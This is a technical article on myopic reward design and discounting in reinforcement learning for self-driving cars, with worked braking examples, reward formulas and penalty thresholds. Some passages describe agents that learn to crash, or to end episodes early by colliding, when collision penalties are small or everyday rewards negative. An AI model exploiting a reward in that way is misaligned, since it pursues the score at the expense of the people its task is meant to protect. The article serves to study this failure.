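# Myopic Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning and the Neglect of Long-Horizon Risk

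## Rewards, returns and the two meanings of "myopic"

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function. In self-driving research, this rule often depends on a few things a computer can measure immediately, such as the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and whether the car has just hit something. All of these can look normal seconds before an accident.

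Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at the speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 30 metres behind a van going at the same speed. The agent driving the car is rewarded for speed and for keeping its distance, and it earns full reward at every step. Fifty metres in front of the van is a queue of stopped traffic, and the van's driver is looking elsewhere. In two seconds the van will hit the queue and stop dead. The lanes on either side are full, so the car can avoid hitting the van only by braking. It needs 39 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it must start braking within about 1.6 seconds. If it doesn't, it can no longer avoid a collision, but its speed and gap stay the same for the remaining 0.4 seconds before the van crashes, and the agent still earns full reward.

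*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if no accident has happened yet but every available sequence of actions leads to one. The paper's example is a car so fast and so close to a pedestrian that it can't stop in time, even if it brakes immediately. Roboticists also use the term "inevitable collision state", which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies to aircraft flying among mountains.

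### The parts of the problem

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. Here it includes the positions and speeds of the car, the van and the queue, and even the van driver's inattention. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent through its sensors. If the only sensor is a radar that measures the van's distance and speed, the observation doesn't include the queue. An action is something the agent can do at each time step, such as brake, accelerate or steer. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and it is what training changes. An episode is one run, from the start of a drive to its end or to a crash.

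For the van example, a simple reward function has three terms:

rₜ = α · vₜ/L − β · gₜ − C · cₜ

The speed term divides the car's speed v at the end of step t by the speed limit L. The gap term g is 1 if the headway is below one second and 0 otherwise. The collision term c is 1 on the step in which the car hits something and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and C set how much each term counts. Headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, as in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026). Here it is 30/25, or 1.2 seconds, so g is 0. A related measure, time-to-collision (TTC), is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The car and the van are going equally fast, so the TTC is infinite.

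Published rewards look much like this. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, gives a formula with only a speed term and a collision term. Farama Foundation's *Highway* states that in the simulator's standard motorway task, a collision earns −1 and the speed reward covers the range from 20 to 30 metres per second. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines current speed with progress along the lane, a deduction for drifting off the lane's centre, and a bonus or penalty when the episode ends. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they surveyed add such terms together, some with weights and some without. The speed term is dense, meaning that it gives feedback at nearly every step, while the collision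 term is sparse, giving feedback only when a crash occurs.

The agent's goal in training is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes two purposes for it. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could go on forever, and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

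The value function V(s) is the agent's learned estimate of the return to expect from state s. For the best possible policy, the true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over all possible next states. In words, a state is worth the reward for the best action now plus the discounted average worth of the state that action leads to.

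This equation also gives a way to learn the values. The agent begins with poor estimates. After each step, the learning algorithm compares the old estimate V(s) with r + γV(s′), calculated from the reward and next state just observed, and moves V(s) slightly towards it. On the first trip that ends in a collision with the van, only the state just before the impact loses value. On a later trip, the state before that one loses value because it leads to a state that now has a low estimate. Over many trips, the effect of the collision penalty spreads back, state by state, to the moment when braking would still have helped.

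This example illustrates the effect with α = 1, C = 100, γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, leaving out the gap term to simplify the sum. A car that never brakes hits the van after 3.2 seconds. It collects about 27 points for speed, and the crash, discounted over 31 steps, subtracts about 73, for a return of about −46. A car that brakes hard at once and then stays stopped behind the wreck forever collects about 14, so braking gives a much higher return.

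### A short-sighted reward and a short-sighted optimiser

The word "myopic" can describe two separate parts of this machinery, and writers do not always say which they mean.

Myopic optimisation trains an agent to maximise only the next reward and ignore all later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) writes this as the Bellman-style objective with the future term deleted, and notes that this is the same as setting γ to 0. In the van example, one step of hard braking slows the car to 24.2 metres per second and earns 0.97, while holding speed earns 1, so the agent holds its speed. The comparison is the same at each later step, so the agent keeps holding its speed until braking can no longer help.

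A reward is myopic when its formula uses only present quantities that do not reflect a hazard until it is close. The three-term reward above is myopic in this sense whatever the value of γ, because none of its terms changes while the car approaches the queue behind the van.

A reward based on the present is not necessarily myopic. Murphy observes that most of the literature defines the reward on the current state and action, or on the latest transition from one state to the next. In the example, the current state already contains the queue at the start. A penalty for driving fast towards stationary traffic, whether or not a van was present, would therefore still be a function of the current state, and it would apply two seconds before the van crashes. The problem with the three-term reward is the choice of quantities it includes.

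An agent can also be myopic when its reward is not. Suppose a supervisor can see the queue and deducts 50 points for any action other than braking. An agent that maximises only its next reward will now brake. Farquhar and colleagues use this combination in their method. They deliberately keep the optimisation short-sighted and base the reward on an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will prove later.

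### Why a reward about the present might be enough

One objection to treating a myopic reward as a fault is that the value function already looks ahead, so a designer who tries to build foresight into the reward by hand is duplicating work that the learning algorithm will do better. The car in the calculation above had a myopic reward that didn't include the queue. It still braked, because the return adds up later rewards and not braking would have led to a crash.

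The Farama Foundation chose not to reward a safe following distance in its simulator. Its designers expect the agent to discover one, since the vehicle in front "could brake at any time" and an agent that follows too closely will sometimes be penalized. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) draws on the standard textbooks for the general rule that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the means of achieving them to the agent. Under this rule, a reward would penalize collisions but not a gap of less than two seconds, because keeping a gap is a means of avoiding collisions.

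A theorem supports the objection. Thomas and colleagues consider an agent that can never leave an unsafe state once it enters one, and that receives a penalty at every step from then on. They assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. For a car, the time it takes to brake to a standstill limits how far ahead the agent has to look. An unsafe action can then earn at most a few steps of the highest reward before the penalties begin, while a safe action earns at least the lowest reward forever. If the penalty is large enough, the safe action always has the higher value, so the optimal policy never enters an irrecoverable state, even if the reward has no term for approaching danger.

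That result concerns the optimal policy in a world where the current state and action fully determine the next state. Thomas and colleagues themselves point out that nobody can compute the optimal values without knowing how the world behaves. For an agent that must learn from experience on a road, the objection holds only if five conditions are met, and each of them can fail.

The hazard has to be visible in the observation. If the van hides the queue, then "30 metres behind a van at 25 metres per second" is the same observation whether the road is blocked or clear, so the agent can give it only one value, an average dominated by uneventful trips. Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing, and notes that a policy based only on the current observation is suboptimal when that observation leaves out part of the state. Memory helps if the queue was in view a few seconds earlier. If the queue was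 never in view, the best the agent can do is keep a longer gap behind every van, which is in effect what Farama Foundation hopes for.

The discount factor sets an effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. This horizon has to be long enough to include the harm the agent should avoid, but designers do not always work it out in seconds. Murphy calculates that γ = 0.95 with steps of 0.1 seconds gives a horizon of about 2 seconds. The car that never brakes hits the van after 3.2 seconds, which is beyond that horizon.

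The weights have to be right. If C is cut from 100 to 10 in the example, driving into the van returns about 19 points, against 14 for braking. An agent that correctly maximised its return would then learn to crash. The collision penalty is hard to set because it has no natural unit and is meaningful only relative to the other terms. Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for balancing these terms by hand. The sign of the everyday rewards also matters. Farama Foundation rules out negative rewards in most of its environments, because an agent that expects to keep losing points while it drives may prefer to end the episode early by colliding.

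The danger also has to occur often enough in training, because value estimates improve only through experience. According to Thomas and colleagues, an agent that learns without a model of the world must run into some safety violations before it can learn to avoid them. Good driving makes these violations even rarer. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical test scenarios for autonomous vehicles, needed a frame-by-frame estimate of collision risk. A Bellman-style recursion was sufficient in theory, but collisions were so rare that, over long safe stretches, the estimate for each frame depended almost wholly on the estimate for the next. The earlier frames received only a weak learning signal and the estimated risk drifted, so *ScenePilot* added a denser signal through reward shaping, which uses extra terms to guide learning.

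Finally, the average outcome has to be what matters. The agent maximises expected return, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Suppose that driving closer to the vehicle ahead earns 2 extra points on every trip but causes a crash, with a 100-point penalty, on one trip in a hundred. The agent gains an average of 1 point per trip by driving closer, so it does. A larger penalty could change that decision, but the agent would still be trading crashes against speed, only at a different rate. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward and cannot directly enforce a hard constraint such as avoiding collisions.

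## Hazards that speed, gap and time-to-collision do not show

A collision penalty gives the agent no feedback until it crashes. To give feedback earlier, designers can add reward terms for speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, headway and time-to-collision (TTC), which a car measures at every step. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that trained or tested agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Roughly 60 of the papers rewarded the agent for keeping to a desired speed. Only a handful included the distance to other vehicles or obstacles, two included TTC, and one included headway.

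### Speed, gap and headway

Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a simulated car for its speed, its position in the lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The speed term compares the car's speed v with a target v*:

r = exp(−(v − v*)²/10) − 1

The term reaches its maximum of 0 when the car drives at exactly the target speed. With a target of 30 metres per second, its value at 25 is −0.92. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses a simpler term for its fast driving mode. It gives a reward of 3 · v/L, where L is the speed limit, and deducts 10 points for exceeding the limit.

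Neither formula includes the condition of the road. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 30 metres per second in 56 metres. If rain halves its grip, the car needs 112 metres to stop but still earns the same speed reward. Abouelazm and colleagues found that designers often fix the target speed at the speed limit and leave out weather and traffic density, but Nageshrao and colleagues adjust their target speed to the traffic.

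The gap d is the distance to the vehicle ahead. Nageshrao and colleagues treat 40 metres as safe at 30 metres per second, and penalize anything less:

r = exp(−(d − 40)²/400) − 1 if d < 40, and 0 otherwise

Fifteen metres is plenty in a car park but very little on a motorway, so a fixed distance suits only one speed. Headway accounts for this by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the car's own speed, h = d/v. Nageshrao and colleagues also penalize a headway below 1.3 seconds, which is 39 metres at 30 metres per second.

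Braoui and colleagues score headway with a curve fitted to 1,341 recordings of people following other cars. The curve peaks at about 1.26 seconds, the headway human drivers typically choose, so the agent earns less reward for following more closely or further back. People choose their gaps in traffic where the car ahead almost never stops dead, so a typical gap may be too short when it does.

Gap and headway also leave out the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind another car moving at the same speed, has a headway of 1.33 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is a stationary lorry instead, the gap and headway are the same, but the car can't stop in time.

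### Time-to-collision

TTC adds the missing speed:

TTC = d / (v − v_lead)

For the stationary lorry, TTC is 40/30, or 1.3 seconds. For the car moving at the agent's speed, it is infinite. Braoui and colleagues add 2 · ln(TTC/2) to the reward when TTC is below 2 seconds, and nothing otherwise. This penalty is 1.4 points at a TTC of one second and grows without limit as TTC approaches zero.

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time-to-collision (TTC) to headway as a measure of risk because, they argue, a small TTC occurs only in situations that demand an immediate response, while a small headway may not be critical. This is a good reason to react to a short TTC, but a long TTC doesn't necessarily mean the situation is safe.

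Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 15 metres apart. Time-to-collision is infinite because the cars have the same speed, although the headway is only 0.5 seconds. The leader then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the follower does the same one second later. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they brake, but the follower travels 30 metres in the second before it brakes, and it started only 15 metres behind. It hits the leader about 2.4 seconds after the leader began to brake.

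To avoid the crash, the follower would have to brake within half a second of the leader starting to brake. At that point, the gap is still 14 metres and the closing speed is only 4 metres per second, so TTC is 3.5 seconds. TTC doesn't fall below the 2-second threshold until 0.78 seconds after the leader starts braking. By then the follower is in an irrecoverable state, assuming that it can't steer around the leader or brake any harder. Braoui and colleagues report that thresholds in the literature range from 1.5 to 5 seconds. Even a 5-second threshold would start the penalty only 0.14 seconds before the last chance to brake.

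The penalty comes late because the TTC formula assumes that both vehicles will keep their current speeds. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) criticizes this assumption for discarding nearly all information about other drivers' intentions. It cites a crash between two self-driving cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition, in which one cause was a "failure to anticipate vehicle intent".

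The two published rewards score the tailgating car differently. Before the leader brakes, the 2019 gap term gives the follower −0.79, close to the worst score of −1. Nageshrao and colleagues also use a separate TTC-based safety check that can replace the agent's action with braking. This check acts only if the agent's car is faster than the one ahead, so it would do nothing here until the leader began to slow.

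Under the 2026 reward, with a speed limit of 30 metres per second, the tailgating car earns 3 points for speed and nothing for TTC. It also earns 0.68 for headway, assuming the leader is 5 metres long, because Braoui and colleagues add the leader's length to the gap. At the best headway it would earn about 5 points in total. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore drop back to a gap of about 33 metres, 3 metres more than it needs in this example. The headway term deals with the hazard that the TTC term misses, but the margin is so small that a reaction time of 1.2 seconds would cause a crash.

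In 25 test runs on a simulated city street, Braoui and colleagues' fast-driving agent had no collisions. The simulator's default car-following model drove the other cars, and the agent averaged only 4.5 metres per second. These tests show that the reward terms work in orderly traffic, but they provide little evidence about sudden braking at motorway speed.

### Queues and cut-ins

Gap, headway and TTC all refer to the vehicle directly ahead, so combining them doesn't reveal a danger elsewhere. None of them captured the queue in front of the van described in the previous section.

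A following distance that meets a published standard may still be too short if the car ahead runs into a queue and stops dead. The agent of Nageshrao and colleagues earns the maximum reward for both speed and gap when it drives at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car of the same speed. If that car stops dead, the agent needs 86 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 8 metres per second squared. The hardest braking available in their simulation is half as strong, so the agent would need more than 140 metres. It couldn't learn about this danger from experience, because the researchers assumed that other cars never hit the vehicle in front of them.

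A cut-in is a hazard that starts in the next lane. Suppose the agent drives at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed, so its headway is 2 seconds and its TTC is infinite. A van 12 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 metres per second, then pulls across. Headway drops immediately to 0.4 seconds and TTC to 1.2 seconds. With a one-second reaction time, the agent's car closes 10 of the 12 metres before it brakes, and it needs another 6 metres to slow to the van's speed. The van may have been signalling or drifting sideways for some time, but none of the terms changed until it entered the lane.

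### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) along a street, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 23.6 metres to stop, 7.5 before braking and 16.1 while braking, so it hits the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second.

The highest speed v from which the car could have stopped in time satisfies

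0.5v + v²/14 = 15

which gives 11.4 metres per second, or 41 km/h. To avoid the crash, the car had to slow down before anyone was in view.

Until the pedestrian appears, the agent gets more reward by not slowing down. The lane ahead is empty, so there is no gap, headway or TTC to penalize. On a street with a limit of 15 metres per second, Braoui and colleagues' speed term gives 3 points per one-second step at the limit and 2.28 at 11.4 metres per second. Slowing for two steps therefore reduces the reward by about 1.4 points, while the collision penalty is 50 points. If we ignore the rewards lost after a crash, slowing down increases the expected reward only if a pedestrian steps out on more than about 3% of such passes. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* uses no gap or TTC term, and its agent also gets more reward by passing the van quickly.

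### What a better reward can repair

The cut-in and the hidden pedestrian expose different kinds of fault. The agent of Nageshrao and colleagues receives the distance and relative speed of up to six surrounding vehicles, measured both along and across the road. It can therefore observe a van drifting towards its lane, but the reward does not account for this hazard. A designer can fix this by adding a reward term for vehicles that may enter the lane, since the agent already has the information it needs to respond to it. The term could use risk fields, which assign a danger level to each part of the road, or the worst-case distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

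In a simulator, a designer can penalize the agent for driving fast towards the pedestrian hidden behind the van, because the program that computes the reward has access to everyone's position. But the agent's observations are the same whether or not anyone is there. As with the hidden queue on the motorway, it can at best learn a general precaution, in this case slowing down for every van that could be hiding someone.

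Even this requires the observation to include the van. Braoui and colleagues' agent receives eight numbers: the passenger's command, its own speed, the speed limit, the gap and relative speed to the car ahead, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to the nearest pedestrian detected crossing the street. A van parked at the roadside changes none of them. A harsher penalty could make this agent drive more slowly everywhere, but couldn't teach it to slow down for vans. A camera image would include the van and perhaps subtler cues, such as feet visible underneath it.

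Memory can sometimes make up for a missing observation. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), a small simulated vehicle's reward depends partly on how close it is to pedestrians, but it sees only one camera frame at a time. Pedestrians leave the frame while still crossing. An agent that remembers earlier frames could take those pedestrians into account.

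In *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026) tested a reward that responds to visible signs of a hidden danger. Their agent uses a camera as it approaches a pedestrian crossing that a parked vehicle partly or fully hides. The reward increases with speed v and falls in proportion to v²/d, where d is the distance to the pedestrian. Stopping within that distance requires braking at half of v²/d, so the penalty rises as a safe stop becomes harder. Written rules adjust the weights of the two terms, and one gives the safety penalty more weight when a vehicle blocks the view of the crossing.

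With all the rules in place, the agent collided in 1–5% of test runs, depending on traffic and visibility. When the researchers removed the rule about blocked views and another about pedestrians on the crossing, but kept all the rules that favour speed, the figure rose to 89–98%. When they also cut back the speed rules, it fell to 6–21%. Most of the failure therefore came from the imbalance between speed and safety, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about blocked views.

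Another option is to estimate the hidden risk and give the estimate to the car's path planner. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to map the risk from areas that the sensors can't see. On recorded driving data from Waymo, they report that it improved minimum TTC by 0.78 times and average TTC by 1.67 times over an earlier method for blocked views. TTC assumes constant speeds, so these gains don't directly show how many collisions the map would prevent.

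### Learning to cross where the view is blocked

Junctions where parked vehicles or buildings block the view are a more direct test of how reinforcement learning handles hidden hazards. Isele and colleagues trained simulated cars to turn left across two lanes with objects blocking the view. The reward was +1 for completing the turn, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. It had no term for gaps, TTC or visibility. The observation was an overhead grid that marked the hidden parts of the road.

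The researchers compared agents that had different actions, along with a hand-written rule that waited for a safe time-to-collision and could creep forward to see better. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision.

| Length of the obstruction | Agent: wait or go | Agent: wait, creep or go | Agent: accelerate, brake or hold speed | TTC rule with creeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
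| 30 m | 29.2% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 0% |
| 60 m | 36.7% | 7.1% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 90 m | 27.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% | 0% |

The agent that could creep learned to edge forward until it could see, although the reward had no term for visibility. It learned this from collisions and successful turns alone, which supports the argument that a value function can supply foresight missing from the reward. The agent still needed an observation that marked the hidden areas and an action that could reveal them. Its collision rate of 4–7% would be unacceptable on a road, but the test was harsh because the other cars never braked for it. The hand-written rule avoided every collision but ran out of time in 12–17% of runs, and its successful turns took about 29 seconds, compared with 12–16 seconds for the creeping agent.

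*Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) compares agents with the same observations but different rewards. For each crossing lane, the agents received the nearest point they could see and the lane's speed limit, as if a car might be arriving at that speed from just out of view. One agent had a conventional reward for crossing successfully and a penalty for collisions. The other instead had a small reward for speed and a larger penalty whenever, under worst-case assumptions, it could neither stop before another vehicle's path nor clear that path in time.

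The agent with the conventional reward tended to drive fast towards the junction and then stop suddenly when a collision was close. The agent with the risk penalty slowed down earlier. It also succeeded more often in scenarios harder than those in training, including dense traffic, severe obstruction and a sensor range cut from 70 metres to 40. The risk penalty helped with hazards the agent couldn't see, but the agent's observations included how far it could see. Part of the gain may also have come from getting feedback at every step, since Kamran and colleagues attribute the other agent's less stable training to its sparse rewards. Both agents drove at no more than 5 metres per second, so the results may not apply to faster roads.

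Five years later, Delavari and colleagues concluded that agents in CARLA were still limited to "short-horizon, reactive control". They based this on the limitations of individual studies, not on a test of their own. In some studies, the agent had no way to predict where other vehicles would go, and the researchers left that for future work. In others, the agent could avoid collisions and stay in lane but couldn't drive to a chosen destination, which is more a problem of navigation than of anticipating hazards. More than 80% of the papers used model-free methods, in which the agent learns without building a model to predict what will happen next. Such agents need not be purely reactive, since the creeping agent of Isele and colleagues learned to look before turning and was also model-free.

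## Discounting, delay and the size of the collision penalty

A reward function with all the right terms can still produce a short-sighted agent if discounting shrinks the collision penalty too much at the point when braking could help. The fraction of the penalty that remains depends on the discount factor γ and the number of steps before the crash.

### Foresight in seconds

The effective horizon in steps is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Multiplying it by the length of a step gives the horizon in seconds. A reward one effective horizon away still keeps a little over a third of its weight, so the horizon isn't a sharp cut-off. At two common settings, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a crash 30 steps away keeps 4% and 74% of its weight, respectively.

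Knox and colleagues list the discount factors and step lengths used in ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The table below gives the horizons calculated from these values for five of the agents: CIRL, which learns city driving from camera images; a racing-game agent by Jaritz and colleagues; two city-driving agents, one by Toromanoff and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues; and a lane-changing agent by Huegle and colleagues.

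| Agent | γ | Step length | Effective horizon | Weight of a crash 3 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 1 s | 4% |
| Jaritz and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 3.3 s | 40% |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 10 s | 74% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 40 s | 93% |
| Huegle and colleagues | 0.99 | 2 s | 200 s | 99% |

Four of the five agents have the same discount factor, yet their horizons range from about 3 seconds to more than 3 minutes. Chen and colleagues' simulator runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, but their agent holds each action for four steps and discounts once per action, which quadruples its horizon. A long horizon doesn't guarantee caution, because the reward may not penalize crashes. Huegle and colleagues' reward, for example, has no collision term.

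A designer who changes the step length can keep the same rate of discounting over time by raising γ to the power of the new length divided by the old one. Huegle and colleagues' γ of 0.99 per two seconds is equivalent to 0.9995 per tenth of a second. CIRL's 0.9 per tenth of a second is equivalent to 0.12 per two seconds.

Longer time steps extend the horizon at a given γ, but the agent acts less often. At 25 metres per second, a car that decides every two seconds travels 50 metres between decisions, so it needs a separate controller to handle emergencies.

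Readers often can't work out these horizons from the papers alone. Only the CIRL paper fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

### How large the penalty has to be

A larger penalty can make up for a short horizon. Thomas and colleagues prove that the best policy never enters an irrecoverable state if the penalty is large enough, and their theorem gives the size required. Let H be the largest number of steps between entering such a state and the accident, −C the reward at every step after the accident, and r_min and r_max the lower and upper limits of the ordinary rewards.

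An unsafe action earns r_max for at most H steps before the penalties begin, so its return is no more than

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action earns at least r_min at every step, so its return is at least

r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action is certain to be better if the second quantity is greater than the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

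For a car, H is roughly the number of steps it takes to brake to a stop. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 3.1 seconds, or about 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and H is 30, C must exceed 22.6 per step at γ = 0.9 and 0.35 at γ = 0.99.

Most driving rewards deduct a single penalty and end the episode. A penalty of C at every step forever has the same discounted value as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), so the two thresholds become single penalties of about 226 and 35. The next table gives the single-penalty threshold for other delays.

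| γ | Accident within 10 steps | Within 30 steps | Within 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 226 | 5,555 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 73 | 414 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 35 | 83 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 30 | 62 |

When γ is close to 1, the penalty only has to exceed what the agent could earn in the steps before the crash. At γ = 0.9, the required penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. If a designer halves the step length to 0.05 seconds but leaves γ at 0.9, the 30-step delay becomes 60 steps, and the penalty needed for the guarantee rises from 226 to more than 5,500.

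These figures are for the worst case, in which reckless driving earns the maximum and safe driving earns nothing. If safe driving always earned at least 0.8 per step, a penalty of 37 would be enough at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the agent would need no penalty, because it would lose more in future rewards from a crash than it could gain by driving recklessly.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a single penalty. If the delay before failure has an upper limit, there is always a finite threshold above which any penalty works. The threshold grows exponentially with the ratio of that delay to the agent's time horizon, so a short-sighted agent can need an extremely large penalty.

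In practice, a very large penalty can interfere with learning. Massiani and colleagues warn that it may lead to poor exploration, and Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C reduced accidents in training but slowed the learning of the task. An agent that crashes often at first may also learn that standing still is the safest policy. To prevent this, *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) started with reduced penalties for collisions and unsafe speeds and raised them steadily over the first 2% of training.

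### Where the guarantee stops

Both proofs assume that the delay before an accident has a known upper limit. This is reasonable for a car that can't brake in time, but less so for a lorry that starts down a long mountain road with failing brakes. If the crash came two minutes (1,200 steps) later, the penalty would have to be about 17 million under the formula, even at γ = 0.99.

The proofs also assume deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Traffic isn't deterministic, and almost every action on a road carries some risk. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if the probability of an eventual accident is at least p, whatever the agent does next. They assume that such an action leads to an accident within H steps with a probability of at least q. Their formula gives a sufficient penalty only if qγ^H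 is greater than p. But they note that q can't be greater than p, and γ^H is less than 1, so this condition can never hold.

Discounting can make a larger risk count for less if the accident comes later. At γ = 0.99, a 1.1% chance of a crash in 30 steps has about the same weight as a 0.8% chance of an immediate one. An agent choosing between the delayed risk and a 0.9% chance of an immediate crash would therefore choose the delayed risk, although it is larger, and increasing the penalty would strengthen that preference.

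A penalty also cannot reliably hold an agent to a permitted level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, a safe one that earns nothing and one that earns a point but leads to failure. The agent always chooses the second action if the penalty is below 10 and never chooses it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the actions are equally good, so an agent that always fails gets the same return as one that fails only as often as the designer allows. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit some risk.

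### The costs of a high discount factor

A γ close to 1 keeps the necessary penalty small, but Knox and colleagues describe discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm. They note that the standard textbook view is to leave it out of the goal altogether for tasks that end, such as a drive to a destination. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that γ's roles in the goal and in learning conflict, because it sets how far ahead the agent's goal extends but also damps errors in the agent's value estimates. They give 0.99 and 0.995 as typical values of γ.

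Variance is one reason for this damping. A return that extends further into the future includes more chance events, such as a light turning red or another driver changing lanes. If the rewards at each step were independent and had the same variance, the variance of the return would be 1/(1 − γ²) times that of a single reward. This is about 5 times at γ = 0.9 and 50 times at γ = 0.99, so the agent would need many more trips at the higher γ to tell a good action from a lucky one.

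A high γ can also amplify errors, because the agent learns each value estimate partly from the next one (bootstrapping). If every update adds an error of up to 0.1 points, the total error can reach 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 point at γ = 0.9 and 10 points at γ = 0.99. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that the accumulated error grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

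Bootstrapping also spreads a crash penalty slowly to the estimates for earlier states. Suppose that each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its new target, and that the agent updates each state once per trip, in the order it visits them. It then takes about 300 trips that end in the crash before the estimate for a state 30 steps earlier reflects roughly half of that state's share of the penalty. Many algorithms replay stored experience, so the agent doesn't need 300 real crashes, but it still needs hundreds of updates. If crashes are rare, most updates come from uneventful driving.

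Raising γ doesn't always make an agent plan ahead. *Planning or Learning* (2026) studied maintenance scheduling for several machines, where the benefit of a repair comes much later than its cost. DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, learned never to do maintenance, and it behaved much the same when the researchers raised γ to 0.999. They suggest a mismatch between the discount factor and the length of the problem, but call this explanation heuristic. DQN's policy led to more failures than the one learned by another algorithm, PPO, but its total cost was lower, so the cost assigned to failures may simply have been too low.

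One safety argument for removing discounting completely is that discounting encourages haste. When γ is below 1, an agent loses value by arriving later. At γ = 0.99 with 0.1-second steps, arriving ten seconds later cuts the weight of the arrival reward by 63%. Steinecker and colleagues set γ to 1 for this reason. Their reward depends mainly on progress along a route, so the total stays finite and is about the same however long the drive takes.

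They trained the agent in simulation and then had it drive two full-sized vehicles 17.3 km around a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. They acknowledge that γ = 1 made training harder and required longer sequences of experience for each update. The agent also received the remaining distance to the destination, which it needed to estimate how much reward was left. The drives show that undiscounted training can work on a real vehicle, but the simulated obstacles were stationary, so the results provide no evidence about drivers who brake suddenly or pull across.

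### Learning over several steps at a time

An n-step return reduces the number of links between a crash and the decision that caused it. Instead of using one observed reward and then the next estimate, the agent adds up n observed rewards before using an estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 10, the penalty for a crash 30 steps away reaches the earlier state in 3 links instead of 30. In the example above, this cuts the number of trips from about 300 to about 30. The discount factor stays the same, so the agent's goal doesn't change.

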